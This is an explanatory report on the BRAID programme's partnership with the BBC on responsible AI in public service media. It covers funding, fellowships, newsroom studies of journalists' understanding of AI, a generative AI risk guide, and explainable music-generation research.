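# BRAID's partnership with the BBC on responsible AI in public service media

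## How the partnership is set up and what the BBC does in it

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is a British research programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI, which means developing and using artificial intelligence in ways that meet ethical, legal and social obligations. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a public funding body, is providing £15.9 million for it. The programme's directors, both at the University of Edinburgh, are Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, and Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of AI. Its two partners are the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and the BBC, the UK's national public broadcaster. The BBC takes part mainly through its research department, BBC Research and Development (BBC R&D).

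Two other ventures at the BBC can be confused with BRAID. BBC R&D hosts the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures (RIC), a publicly funded research centre that sets its own agenda. The BBC also runs a programme for using generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) in its output. BRAID and RIC share staff and subject matter but have separate grants, and neither runs the BBC's programme. Knowing who pays for each helps readers weigh a university study of BBC journalists differently from a BBC manager's account of a BBC trial.

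### Why AI raises particular questions for public service media

Public service media are broadcasters and online services with a legal or charter duty to serve the public. The British public funds the BBC through an annual licence fee, which was £174.50 when Streaming Media described BBC R&D's research plans. This arrangement comes with obligations that are optional for commercial publishers.

Impartiality is the most familiar of them. Fortune (2024) tied the BBC's caution over AI to its public funding and its remit for "impartial, high-quality and distinctive" output. Language models can pick up slants from their training text. A slanted summary might be acceptable at a partisan newspaper, but the BBC would be failing to provide the impartial service the public pays for if it published one.

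Accountability is harder to establish when a story's prominence is set by a recommender system, software that picks what each user sees next. If a listener complains that a story was buried, an editor who made that choice can give a reason, but the staff in charge of a recommender system may have none to give. For this reason, much of the Edinburgh work with the BBC concerns explainability, which is how far people can understand what an AI system does and why.

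The BBC's duty to serve everybody raises different problems. Personalisation gives each user a slightly different BBC, which is in some tension with the idea of a service the whole country shares. A transcription tool that works poorly for some accents would give some licence-fee payers a worse service than others get for the same fee.

The BBC also depends on technology companies, both for tools its staff use and for reaching audiences. It has been training teams on Microsoft Copilot, Adobe Firefly and GitHub Copilot, according to the trade outlet IBC, although BBC R&D has also been developing its own language models. Audiences, meanwhile, increasingly get news through other companies' AI. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by Ofcom, the UK media regulator, which also found that the BBC still dominates as a news source.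 One of the three hypotheses behind BBC R&D's research plan is that AI will drive all user interaction.

The BBC probably can't stay out of AI. In the Centre for Data, Culture and Society's *Public Service Media & AI*, Edinburgh researchers point out that the BBC has a mandate to innovate technologically in the public interest. They also describe the public service media sector as short of money, under pressure from hostile governments and facing crises of legitimacy, which leaves it poorly placed to absorb expensive mistakes.

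### Edinburgh and the BBC before BRAID

The University of Edinburgh and the BBC had already been working together on these questions. In the ICE-AI project, Edinburgh researchers spent two years doing immersive research within the BBC's editorial, product and policy teams. A follow-up project drew on that work to make AI systems clearer to journalists and to help the BBC deal with the hazards those systems pose for journalism, according to Design Informatics' *Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA)*.

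Workshops on a research agenda for public service media and AI ran from November 2021 to January 2022. Bronwyn Jones, a social scientist at Edinburgh who was then also a journalist at BBC News, hosted them with Luger and Peter Bell, a specialist in speech technology. Public broadcasters had made only limited use of AI, and some of their staff resisted it. In Design Informatics' *Constructing the Agenda*, the organisers asked whether the obstacle was cost, capacity or trust, or whether the values behind AI systems clashed with those of public service media.

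In workshops, scholars from several disciplines and people from the industry discussed law and regulation, journalism, ethics, language and voice technology, inequality and sustainability, and labour. Two themes stood out. Public broadcasters needed to work out what their founding principles mean in a digital setting and how to build them into systems. They also needed to involve the users of a technology, whether citizens or staff, in its design. The workshops were a way of choosing what to study and produced no measurements. The BBC contributed to that choice through Rhianne Jones, a research lead at BBC R&D, who advised on the themes, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Meet the Team*.

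### BRAID's money and dates

BRAID began as Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem, a £3.5 million programme for which Edinburgh College of Art announced Luger and Vallor as directors. The University of Dundee's *Launch of the BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) programme* describes it as a three-year initiative at the time of its launch event on 15 September 2023. The current figures are £15.9 million and six years. The smaller sum may have covered only part of the work, so comparing the two sums doesn't reliably show how much the programme grew.

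The programme's published end dates differ. Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)* lists it as running from 1 November 2022 to 30 November 2028 (six years and a month). *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, from the AHRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), lists October 2022 to May 2029 but still calls it a six-year programme. Neither page gives a reason for the difference. UKRI updated its page on 26 October 2026, so an extension of a few months seems the most likely explanation.

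Much of the money goes to projects with no obvious link to broadcasting. Ten scoping projects shared £2.2 million to spend six months from February 2024 studying what responsible AI means in fields such as education, policing and the creative industries. Larger "demonstrator" projects, each meant to test an intervention in a real setting, started in January 2025 and run for three years. BRAID has also funded seven collaborations between British and American researchers and commissioned seven artworks for an exhibition during the Edinburgh festivals of August 2025. The BBC is a partner in the programme as a whole, but does not necessarily take part in each of these.

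### What the BBC contributes

The BBC's role is harder to document than the Ada Lovelace Institute's. The AHRC selected the Institute as BRAID's official collaborating partner, and UKRI named no other partner in its call for the scoping projects. By the launch in September 2023, the BBC was also listed as a partner, and UKRI now names BBC R&D alongside the Institute.

The BBC's clearest contribution is to the BRAID fellowships, which pay university researchers to work on a problem with an outside organisation. The first call went out in October 2023. Edinburgh Innovations' *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI* (2023) describes funding for 12 or 18 months, with applicants either working with a participating organisation, such as the BBC, or nominating their own partner. The Scottish AI Alliance's *AI, Arts and humanities research, and BRAID Fellowships* lists the BBC, Microsoft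 and Ikea among the organisations that set challenges for applicants. The BBC's challenge is less clear. Edinburgh Innovations did not summarise it, but did summarise three others: Microsoft Research wanted joyful and empowering experiences with AI, Inter-Ikea asked how company culture affects the adoption of AI, and the Scottish Parliament wanted help for its members in responding to AI.

The awards followed on 7 May 2024 (Edinburgh Innovations, 2024). Seventeen fellows shared a £2.4 million scheme, or roughly £140,000 each if the whole sum went to them. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* lists BBC R&D as the partner of two fellows, Bahareh Heravi of the University of Surrey and Nick Bryan-Kinns of the University of the Arts London. Heravi's project concerns AI literacy, and Bryan-Kinns works on explainable generative AI. These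 subjects are the best available clue to what the BBC asked for, though either researcher could have proposed the topic independently.

A third fellow, Kate Wright of the University of Edinburgh, worked on responsible AI in international public service media with the Public Media Alliance rather than the BBC. In November, Macapagal (2026) reported in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy at Ukraine's National Public Broadcasting Company* that BRAID-funded research had influenced the AI strategy of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster.

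UKRI now counts 25 fellowships. Some of the extra eight may come from the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*, a 2025 digital policy scheme that the Academy ran in collaboration with BRAID. Its topics included restoring trust in media.

The BBC did not set a named challenge in the latest funding round. Pirie (2026), in *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September*, promised a mix of challenges from outside organisations and projects devised by academics. The call offered £620,000, and its challenges came from the National Lottery Heritage Fund, on environmental intelligence in heritage investment, and the visual effects company Framestore, on artistry in effects production. Applicants could also bring another partner, so they could still propose a project with the BBC until the deadline of 5 November 2026. BRAID UK's *Open Opportunities* still presents the BBC as a partner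 of the whole programme, so the lack of a BBC challenge is not evidence that relations have cooled.

The BBC has supplied research problems, a place for fellows to work on them, and advice from its own staff. Whether it has also supplied money is not public. All the funding that UKRI and the university report for BRAID is public research funding, and neither mentions a cash contribution from the BBC or a figure for staff time or the use of BBC venues. They also do not publish the terms of the partnership. This matters more than the missing financial information because outsiders cannot tell what access the BBC guarantees to researchers, or whether it may comment on findings about itself before they are published.

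### RIC and the two Joneses

In December 2023 Rhianne Jones won a Future Leaders Fellowship, a UKRI grant for promising researchers in universities and businesses (date from Cardiff University's *New Future Leaders Fellows announced*, 2023). UKRI's *75 new Future Leaders Fellows and upcoming rounds announced* lists her as one of 75 fellows sharing £101 million, with the BBC as her institution. Her £1.9 million grant pays for RIC.

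The fullest description of the centre comes from a BBC job advertisement on the vacancy site Jobijoba, and the wording appears to be the BBC's own. It describes RIC as a "new independent research centre" that sits in BBC R&D and works with the BBC and 12 partner organisations on the social, editorial and ethical challenges that technology raises for public media. RIC's grant comes from UKRI rather than the BBC's budget, but its director and the colleagues around her work for the BBC. "Independent" is therefore a fair description of RIC's funding and stated agenda, but its independence is more doubtful when it studies the BBC itself.

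Bronwyn Jones, who ran the earlier workshops, works on both sides of the partnership. She splits her time between being a Translational Fellow on BRAID and a research lead at RIC, according to Edinburgh College of Art. Her name on a publication therefore does not show which programme paid for it. She also leads BRAID's theme on AI, public media and democracy, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She spent 15 years as a journalist, some of them at the BBC. That background gives her an understanding of newsrooms that few academics have, and also makes her something of an insider when she studies the BBC's.

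| | Who funds it | Who hosts it | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAID | AHRC (£15.9 million) | University of Edinburgh | Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor |
| RIC | UKRI (£1.9 million fellowship) | BBC R&D | Rhianne Jones |
| The BBC's generative AI programme | The BBC, from its own budget | The BBC | Peter Archer, with Rachel Jupp as editorial executive |

The names in the last row come from Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, which also reported that an internal steering group would oversee the BBC's use of AI. UKRI ultimately funds both BRAID and RIC, because the AHRC is part of it, but through separate grants.

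### The BBC's principles and its use of generative AI

Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, set out the corporation's three AI principles in October 2023. The BBC promises to use AI only in ways that serve the public, to put creative people and their work first, and to be transparent with audiences when it uses the technology. Staff, freelancers and outside partners must also follow its editorial guidelines. The principles are so broad that almost any project could claim to meet them, so much depends on the detailed guidance.

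The most detailed public account of how the BBC uses generative AI dates from 2025, and practice has probably changed since. By then, IBC reported, the BBC was using AI to subtitle programmes on its audio service, BBC Sounds, and to turn local radio football commentaries into live text, which journalists checked before publication. In news it used AI mostly behind the scenes, including to translate reporting for its language services, and people checked the results. The guidance that Broadcast described ruled out generative AI for factual research and news stories, and the BBC promised to label AI use wherever audiences might otherwise feel misled. BBC Studios, its commercial arm, has since set up an AI Creative Lab. In IBC's *BBC AI lab's Alice Taylor*, the lab's director describes "strong, cautious enthusiasm" among production teams. In *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*,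 Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (July 2026) compared the BBC with Reuters and the Guardian and concluded that each uses AI in ways that fit its funding and editorial values.

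## Interviews and action research inside the BBC

Edinburgh researchers were studying AI in the BBC's newsrooms three years before BRAID began. Their ICE-AI project, with the BBC as its partner, ran from September 2019 to May 2022. It was funded by PETRAS, a research centre for the security of internet-connected devices that is itself funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project* (Luger and Jones, 2022) describes the project as a study of whether journalists can understand the AI in their tools, and what would help if they can't.

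### What 14 journalists made of AI

The main published study from ICE-AI, *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022), appeared in November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used documents to outline where AI was used in BBC news production, and interviews with 14 journalists to examine how they made sense of it. AI was spreading, but the journalists' understanding had not kept up, and they were filling the gaps with "guesswork and imagination". The title refers to the fact that many of them suspected AI was all around them but couldn't point to an example in the tools they used every day.

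Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Luger later developed the argument in a chapter of *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism*, edited by D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues (2025). They define intelligibility as comprehension that enables intentional action, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. By this definition, transcription software is not yet intelligible to a reporter who knows that it uses machine learning but doesn't know when to distrust a transcript.

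The chapter gives three reasons why AI is hard to understand. The term is vague, so people lump robots from films together with the voice assistants on their phones. Designers also make interfaces as smooth as possible, which hides the AI behind them. And many systems are "black boxes", either because a company keeps the workings secret or because even the engineers can't trace how a neural network reached its output. A glossary helps with vague terms and a tougher contract might help with secrecy, but neither helps when nobody can interpret the network.

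Luger and Jones found barriers at the level of the system, the individual, the profession or organisation, and society, and judged institutional readiness to be low. The 2022 article therefore treats the problem as social and cultural as well as technical, which suggests that better explanations in the software will not be enough. It recommends that public broadcasters work on the problem with individuals, organisations and the wider community.

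The fourteen interviews are evidence that some BBC journalists were guessing, although the BBC has its own research department, and of how the guessing works. They are too few to establish what share of the BBC's journalists were doing so.

### From interviews to workshops

The team also used action research, in which investigators work with the people they study and try to change a practice as well as describe it. *Action research at the BBC* (2025), an article in the journal *Journalism* co-written by Bronwyn Jones, reports on action research carried out from 2020 to 2023.

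Jones and Jones (2024), in *Making news work*, describe nine workshops from the same period, each lasting one to two hours, that followed the desk research and interviews. Three of them brought together six to ten BBC journalists to explore what present and future uses of AI would mean for their profession. The participants helped to design plausible futures and visual objects, which gave the group something specific to argue over. The other six workshops combined people from industry with academics. Their topics closely match those of the agenda-setting workshops of 2021 and 2022, so they are probably the same workshops. A further workshop, on the risks of generative AI, included news managers as well as journalists, technologists and academics.

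Part of this work took place under PubVIA, the follow-up to ICE-AI. PubVIA ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with funding from EPSRC and PETRAS. According to Design Informatics, the plan was to hold six workshops where technologists and journalists would share knowledge by discussing future scenarios, to develop guidelines with the BBC's policy and strategy teams, and to build a collection of scenarios for others to use.

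The chapter credits BRAID alongside PETRAS, the UKRI fellowship behind RIC, an Economic and Social Research Council grant to the University of Edinburgh, and BBC R&D. BRAID began in late 2022, so it can have supported at most the writing and the last part of the fieldwork.

The article's central finding is that most journalists have little say in which AI tools their newsroom develops, how it negotiates for them or whether it refuses them. A passage quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* describes most journalists as "users" of tools that others have made and "observers" of what AI does to their industry. There were exceptions, such as the journalists who worked beside software engineers in BBC News Labs, the news division's innovation unit. But the wider editorial staff did not regularly take part in discussions about new technology.

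This caused problems for the technologists too. The BBC's innovation teams told the researchers that getting newsrooms to take up new tools was a core challenge. Journalists knew what a tool would have to do to satisfy an editor but felt too unsure of the technology to contribute, while engineers were trying to work out editorial priorities without enough help from journalists.

The action research almost certainly drew on the same interviewees as the 2022 article, so only its workshops add new evidence. The chapter refers readers to that article for its 14 interviews, and The Journalist's Resource reports "more than a dozen" for the action research.

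### What changed in the newsroom

According to the chapter, journalists began to think they could influence the technology only when someone brought them together and gave them time to discuss it. In the workshops, they applied their expertise, raised concerns and suggested other uses for AI, often with the BBC's public service duties in mind.

The BBC also developed its oversight of AI during the research. It created posts such as a responsible data and AI manager, set up an AI governance group, and from 2022 had teams tracking AI tools and assessing their risks. It was moving from general principles towards mandatory rules based on the risk of each use. But journalists and editors engaged little with the forums, mailing lists and working groups meant to spread knowledge.

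It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. They don't claim credit for the governance changes, and ChatGPT would have forced the BBC to write new rules anyway. The change in journalists' confidence is more closely linked to the workshops, but the evidence for it is what the organisers observed there. The chapter doesn't name any BBC tool that was redesigned or abandoned as a result, or report any later check on whether the confidence lasted.

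The team recommends glossaries shared by editorial and technical staff, a go-to person for AI in each newsroom, time off the rota to learn, and workshops in which journalists can object to a prototype before it is finished. Most of these take staff time. Bronwyn Jones told The Journalist's Resource that journalists treat such sessions as a break from the "hamster wheel" of production. According to the same account, newsroom leaders must agree to release them. A newsroom short of reporters would probably cancel these sessions first.

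### The 2023 review of generative AI risks

The most immediately usable product of this work was *Generative AI & Journalism* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2023), a short guide for journalists and newsroom leaders dated 6 June 2023. It lists 19 risks under editorial, legal and societal headings, and draws on existing research, workshops with BBC staff, and interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists. Jones, Jones and Luger made the guide with BBC R&D as part of PubVIA, so it is a PETRAS output and does not credit BRAID.

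The guide gives the cause of each editorial risk, its implications for a newsroom and some real cases. Fabrication, for example, can occur because a language model reproduces patterns from its training text and has no built-in mechanism to ensure that its output is true, so it can write a plausible sentence that is subtly wrong. When the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested GPT-3 for writing fact boxes, it found invented numbers and wrongly connected facts, and editing the results took longer than editing boxes that people had written. The Irish Times published a hoax opinion piece made with ChatGPT and had to apologise.

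The guide's most useful point may be about sub-editors, whose checks rely on the reporter's skill in finding and judging sources, and whose experience has trained them to spot human mistakes. A reporter who misremembers a report will usually garble it in a recognisable way, whereas a chatbot may supply a neat citation to a report that doesn't exist. An extra human check therefore protects less than it seems to, unless the checker knows what to look for.

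Some of this is now out of date. Jones and colleagues wrote that most generative tools could not show where their information came from, but chatbots now routinely search the web and link to pages, though someone still has to check whether those pages support the claims. The guide also deliberately covers only risks, not benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether a newsroom should use a particular tool. Its warnings about contracts, leaked data and reliance on a few companies have probably lasted better because they depend less on the quality of any one model.

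### Why the BBC's principles are hard to put into practice

The Edinburgh team mostly asked what journalists understood, whereas *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) examines what the people who build and supervise the BBC's systems do with its published principles. Hannes Cools, a University of Amsterdam researcher, worked inside BBC R&D's Responsible Innovation team. Between September and December 2023 he interviewed 22 staff for 45 to 75 minutes each and ran a workshop in London with six participants. In the acknowledgements he thanks Rhianne and Bronwyn Jones for their guidance but mentions no funder, so there are no grounds for crediting the study to BRAID.

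Cools interviewed six user-experience designers, five data scientists, four people with responsible AI roles, three editorial leads, two data managers and two members of the legal staff, so very few were the kind of journalist the Edinburgh team had interviewed. He studied two principles, explainability and transparency. Transparency means disclosing enough about a system for others to check and criticise it.

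The "principles-to-practices gap" is researchers' term for the difference between an organisation's stated AI principles and what its staff do. The cause that stands out in Cools's interviews is that nobody was clearly responsible for the principles. Some respondents thought Editorial Policy was responsible, while others named the Responsible AI group or the lawyers. Others said that everybody who worked with AI was responsible, but a colleague replied that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". One designer had "no idea who's responsible now".

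Professional differences made this worse. Editorial staff saw transparency as a matter of impartiality and trust. Data scientists saw it as understanding and improving their algorithms, designers as using wording that audiences could follow, and lawyers as complying with data protection law. Each view is reasonable, but a team that meets its own standard of transparency may not meet the others'.

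Timing was another cause. A member of the responsible AI staff said that some colleagues first thought about explainability at the prototype stage, when changes are usually more expensive. Respondents also felt that the BBC put more effort into being open with audiences than into explaining AI to its own staff, who had little time to learn the technology's limits. Sometimes the obstacle was outside the BBC. Workshop participants described a large technology company that would not disclose how its tool worked, and the BBC's lawyers had to help find a solution.

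### Transparency from policy to screen

The BBC's machine learning principles and its newer AI principles both call for transparency. Its recommender systems show how this principle is applied in daily work.

Technical teams hold regular demonstrations to show editorial staff how a recommender chooses programmes. For a feature that pins items in BBC Sounds, they also had to complete "decision logs", which recorded choices so that editors and data scientists could agree on them. Several departments then had to sign off the work. A data manager said this forced teams to be open about their decisions, though respondents also connected it with the BBC's slow, cautious approach to new systems.

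One case from the workshop shows why editors want to be involved. A BBC recommender had recommended a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. Software that matches programmes by subject could easily pair the two. An editor would see the harm at once, but can only prevent a repeat if somebody can explain what the system was matching on.

Designers then turn the principle into something the audience can see, such as a label reading "Why you're seeing this" that leads to a short explanation. One designer was working on four levels of disclosure, from basic information for everybody to specialist access to raw data. The levels were meant to address a disagreement among staff. A data scientist told Cools that most viewers don't care about such statements and just want the programme, while a colleague in responsible AI insisted that the BBC must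 be explicit "at all times" or audiences will start to question everything it does. The levels are a sensible compromise, but Cools interviewed no viewers, so his study doesn't show whether they would read the label or trust the BBC more because of it.

In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework with working groups and committees that review particular uses of AI. Respondents expected a questionnaire and mandatory training to bring the scattered approvals together. Cools argues that the framework could be a model for other media organisations. He may be right, but his interviews ended the month before it took effect, so they record what staff hoped for rather than how it worked.

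### Small samples and old interviews

Cools and the Edinburgh team together interviewed 36 people, all at one unusually large and well-resourced broadcaster. Cools found his first respondents through a single contact at the BBC, and they referred him to others. This method tends to find people who already care about the subject, so the rest of the BBC may well have been more confused about responsibility than his interviewees were. He warns that the views are those of individuals and only hint at differences between departments. His account of what leaders think deserves particular caution because none of the interviewees he lists has a post in corporate leadership or strategy.

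The dates of the interviews matter more than the number of people interviewed. The 14 journalists gave their interviews before ChatGPT existed, when AI at work meant tools such as transcription and recommendations. When Cools did his interviews, the BBC did not allow staff to use ChatGPT or Google's Bard for work, and he excluded generative AI from his study. The BBC has since announced a pilot of Style Assist, which uses a language model trained by its own researchers to rewrite stories from local reporters in the BBC's house style. Journalists who use it know that AI is involved. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) now applies the BBC's editorial standards to any AI that staff use to create, present or distribute content.

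The finding that journalists can't see AI is probably less true now of chatbots and writing tools. It may still hold for AI that suppliers add to ordinary office software, which the chapter in D'Arma and colleagues describes as a growing problem for the BBC's auditors. The finding that journalists don't shape their tools depends less on conditions in 2022, since using a chatbot doesn't give them a say in how it works or whether the newsroom buys it.

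### Researchers who work for the BBC

Another objection is that two of the chapter's three authors, Rhianne and Bronwyn Jones, worked for the BBC when they wrote it. The chapter discloses this in its account of methods but later declares no competing interests. Cools, the third author, did not work for the BBC, but he depended on the same team for access.

Working this way let the researchers read internal documents and talk to technology teams whose work outsiders rarely see. They also knew how to explain unfamiliar ideas in language that journalists already use, which *Action research at the BBC* calls translational work. Jones and Jones argue that researchers should have "skin in the game" and state openly which values guide their work, because this brings criticising a practice closer to improving it. They acknowledge that the approach also has shortcomings.

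The published findings give little sign that the researchers went easy on the BBC as their employer. They reported low readiness, journalists on the margins and principles that nobody was responsible for. Bias is more likely in their recommendation of more workshops, since they ran the workshops themselves and judged that they had helped. That judgement may still be right, but a newsroom deciding whether to spend staff time on such workshops would want evidence from somebody who hadn't designed them. The interviews could have been biased in either direction, because a journalist might admit ignorance more readily to a colleague but hesitate to criticise a tool that came from the colleague's department.

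For comparison, two university researchers, Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt, observed dozens of online meetings between March and October 2023 in a project by the Associated Press, an American news agency, to bring AI to local newsrooms. They reported that participating newsrooms doubted a central promise of the project, that AI would free up staff time, because people still had to check the output. Aimee Rinehart, who helped run the project, told The Journalist's Resource that she valued the "slight distance" of an outside observer, and conceded that the promise "hasn't really been proven".

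## Fellowship projects on AI literacy and explainable generative AI

The earlier interviews had found BBC journalists guessing at how their tools worked. The two BRAID fellows partnered with BBC R&D took on closely related problems. Bahareh Heravi set out to study what journalists need to know to use AI responsibly, and Nick Bryan-Kinns set out to make generative tools understandable to people who create programmes and music. Little is public about what either did inside the BBC. The partnership's most developed work on AI literacy, a framework for teenagers, was not part of either fellowship.

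### AI literacy for journalists

AI literacy is the knowledge and judgement a person needs to understand, use and question AI. Heravi's fellowship is titled "Enhancing Responsible AI Literacy at BBC and beyond". She is an associate professor at the University of Surrey, and was lead data scientist at the Irish Times in 2015 and 2016 and the founding director of University College Dublin's data journalism programme.

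The best guide to her thinking is the abstract of her BRAID talk in Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*. AI can improve reporting and help newsrooms reach audiences, but it can also cause harm on a global scale and damage a media organisation's reputation. The ChatGPT hoax damaged The Irish Times's reputation some years after Heravi left the paper. An editor who knew how easily a chatbot can imitate a sincere columnist might have insisted on speaking to the author before publishing.

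Heravi describes AI literacy by its goal, which is to let journalists handle ethical difficulties and use AI responsibly while keeping their integrity and the public's trust. Anyone designing a course would still have to decide what journalists need to learn to reach it. That could be roughly how a language model produces a sentence, how to spot an invented source, or which uses of AI the BBC's guidance prohibits. These require different training, and a reporter could be good at one and poor at the others.

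Only an outline of her plans is on record. The University of Surrey's *Leading PAI academic awarded prestigious fellowship to work on responsible AI* (2024) announced a project with BBC R&D but gave no methods or targets. There is no readily available final report from the fellowship, nor any public account of which BBC staff took part, what they did or whether their use of AI changed. The funding lasted 18 months at most, so the work has probably finished.

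### Why a musician needs a different explanation from an engineer

Bryan-Kinns is professor of creative computing at the University of the Arts London. His fellowship, "Explainable Generative AI in the BBC", applies explainable AI to creative work at the BBC and elsewhere. Its aims are transparency, intelligibility and accountability, according to *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues).

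An engineer who gets a strange result from a model wants to know what caused it, and can stop to test the training data and the code. A musician in the middle of an improvisation wants to know what will happen if she moves a control, and she needs to hear the answer almost at once. A radio producer has more time but a similar need. If the music under an interview is too busy, he wants fewer notes and the same tune, and a correct description of the neural network would not help him get that.

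Most commercial generative AI tools rely on text prompts. In *Explainability Paths for Sustained Artistic Practice with AI*, Tecks, Peschlow and Vigliensoni (2024) observe that few people with a lasting practice in sound or music have adopted generative audio models. Typing a description makes the models easy to try, but it doesn't give musicians the precise control they need to keep a piece coherent over time. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) find the same problem in video, where prompt-based tools keep the model's workings "invisible and remote". They propose showing artists how the words of a prompt shape the video and letting them use that information as creative material. Both work at Bryan-Kinns's university and wrote the chapter for a book he is editing. Neither paper has a known connection with the BBC.

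### Earlier work: a music generator with labelled controls

The clearest example of Bryan-Kinns's approach is a project that predates his fellowship. He directed it at Queen Mary University of London, which funded it, and neither BRAID nor the BBC was involved. *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues, 2023) first reviews 87 papers on AI music systems (XAI means explainable AI). In 73 of them, the system generated music without any human collaboration. In 76, a person could tell that the system had produced something but couldn't reliably tell what it had done with their input.

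The team then modified an existing model, MeasureVAE, which generates one bar of melody at a time. Its encoder turns a bar of music into a list of 256 numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a bar. Each list is a point in a 256-dimensional space called the latent space. Changing the numbers and decoding the result gives a new melody.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 Irish folk tunes, and it could reproduce a bar almost perfectly. But nobody could say what any of the 256 numbers meant. Changing one usually made no difference a listener would notice, because the model had spread each musical quality across many numbers.

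To fix this, the team reserved four of the numbers for four qualities that can be measured in a score:

- rhythmic complexity
- note range, the distance between the lowest and highest notes
- note density, the number of notes in the bar
- average interval jump, the typical distance between one note and the next

They then added a penalty to the training. Take note density, and suppose that bar *i* has more notes than bar *j*. The reserved number should then be higher for bar *i* as well. If *a* is the measured quality and *z* is the reserved number, the penalty is the average, over all pairs of bars in a batch, of

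(tanh(*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*) − sgn(*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*))²

The first term maps the difference between the reserved numbers into the range from −1 to +1. The second term is +1 if bar *i* has more notes, −1 if it has fewer and 0 if they are equal. The penalty is therefore small when the two bars are in the same order on both measures, and large when the order is reversed. As training reduces the penalty, increasing the reserved number becomes a way to add notes. The team took this technique, called latent space regularisation, from earlier research.

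The method worked well by the team's own measure, which scores how accurately a single number predicts the musical quality it is meant to represent. Note range and note density each scored 0.99, average interval jump 0.91 and rhythmic complexity 0.80. Without the penalty, all four scores were below 0.001. Adding the labels only slightly reduced accuracy on music held back from training, with the model reconstructing 99.68% correctly, compared with 99.77% for the ordinary version.

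A user sees two square pads on a screen. Dragging a dot across the left-hand pad changes the rhythmic complexity and note range of a melody, and doing the same on the right-hand pad changes its note density and interval jump. The new bar plays immediately and appears as a piano roll, a chart of notes used in music software. A white dot marks the settings of the original melody so the user can return to them. Coloured maps show which parts of each pad give high or low values.

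The user controls four qualities of one bar of music, and the other 252 numbers stay fixed. She can't change the sound of the instrument or shape a whole tune. The demonstration responds quickly partly because it plays stored results instead of running the model live. The team had generated all 10,000 combinations in advance, using ten settings for each quality.

### Whether a control counts as an explanation

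The pads let a user learn what a control does, but they don't show why the model chose a particular note, so one could object that they explain nothing. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues think that artists need the "gist" of what a model is doing more than an account of how it functions. This fits the action-based definition of intelligibility that the Edinburgh team used with journalists. By that definition, the pads succeed if a musician can predict what a movement will do and use it to get the bar of music she wants.

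This is probably enough for the musician. But the BBC has to answer to the public for what it broadcasts, so it may also need to know whose recordings trained the model and on what terms, which sliders can't show. The pads make the model easier to understand but do very little for accountability, which was also an aim of the fellowship.

The 2023 paper reports no trial with users, so it doesn't establish whether musicians would find the pads useful. The high scores show that the numbers track the measured qualities, but composers might prefer to adjust other qualities, and the team admits that its choice was "somewhat arbitrary". The ordinary model is also a weak comparison, because its controls have almost no audible effect. The researchers suggest a fairer test against controls that change the music noticeably but have no musical meaning attached.

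The systems that a BBC producer might use are also far more complex than a model of single bars of folk melody. Tecks and colleagues note that Jukebox, an older song generator, learned from more than 1.2 million songs. Four labelled numbers might be far too few for a model that also handles voices, harmony and instruments, and adding dozens more would bring back the confusion that the labels were meant to remove.

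### The XAIxArts manifesto

BRAID money helped pay for a later publication, *XAIxArts Manifesto* (Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in February. The manifesto also acknowledges Responsible AI UK, another British programme, and the University of the Arts London. "XAIxArts" stands for "explainable AI for the arts". The manifesto started at a workshop in 2024, where 39 researchers and creative practitioners drew a mind map of the subject. The authors wrote a draft over the next two days and displayed it as a poster, and people at the surrounding conference attached comments to it.

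It mainly criticises explainable AI for being "technocentric", because researchers have mostly explained how a model works or why it reached a decision, for the sake of productivity. It argues for a wider meaning of explainability that also covers the training data, its biases and the energy a model consumes. This partly fills the gap left by the pads. Among other things, the manifesto calls for consent before anyone uses data to train AI, and for openness about where the data came from.

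The manifesto has four themes: empowerment, inclusion and fairness; the value of artistic practice; hacking and glitches; and openness. Many of its requests are familiar, such as residencies for artists in AI laboratories and tools that disabled artists can use. The theme of glitches is more unusual. Artists have long broken machines on purpose to see how they work, and the manifesto argues that AI's errors can be revealing in the same way. If an image generator keeps drawing hands with six fingers, viewers can infer something about what it has and hasn't learned. This approach might appeal to someone making an experimental music programme. BBC News could hardly accept such errors in its output, but it could use them to teach its staff.

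The manifesto is evidence of what a group of people already interested in the subject would like to happen. It includes no test of whether its proposals help artists and doesn't mention the BBC. No final report or BBC-specific tool from Bryan-Kinns's fellowship is readily available.

### A framework for 14- to 19-year-olds

The manifesto asks for AI literacy programmes for artists, but RIC chose a much larger audience, people aged 14 to 19. In April 2025 it began work with We Are Open Co-op, a small collective with a background in digital literacy, on what public broadcasters should teach this age group about AI. The co-op's posts from that spring describe a project with RIC alone. In *Supporting AI Literacies for Young Adults Aged 14-19*, Doug Belshaw, a member of the co-op, describes the finished report as a collaboration between RIC, BRAID and the co-op. He writes that delays held up publication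 until just before Easter 2026.

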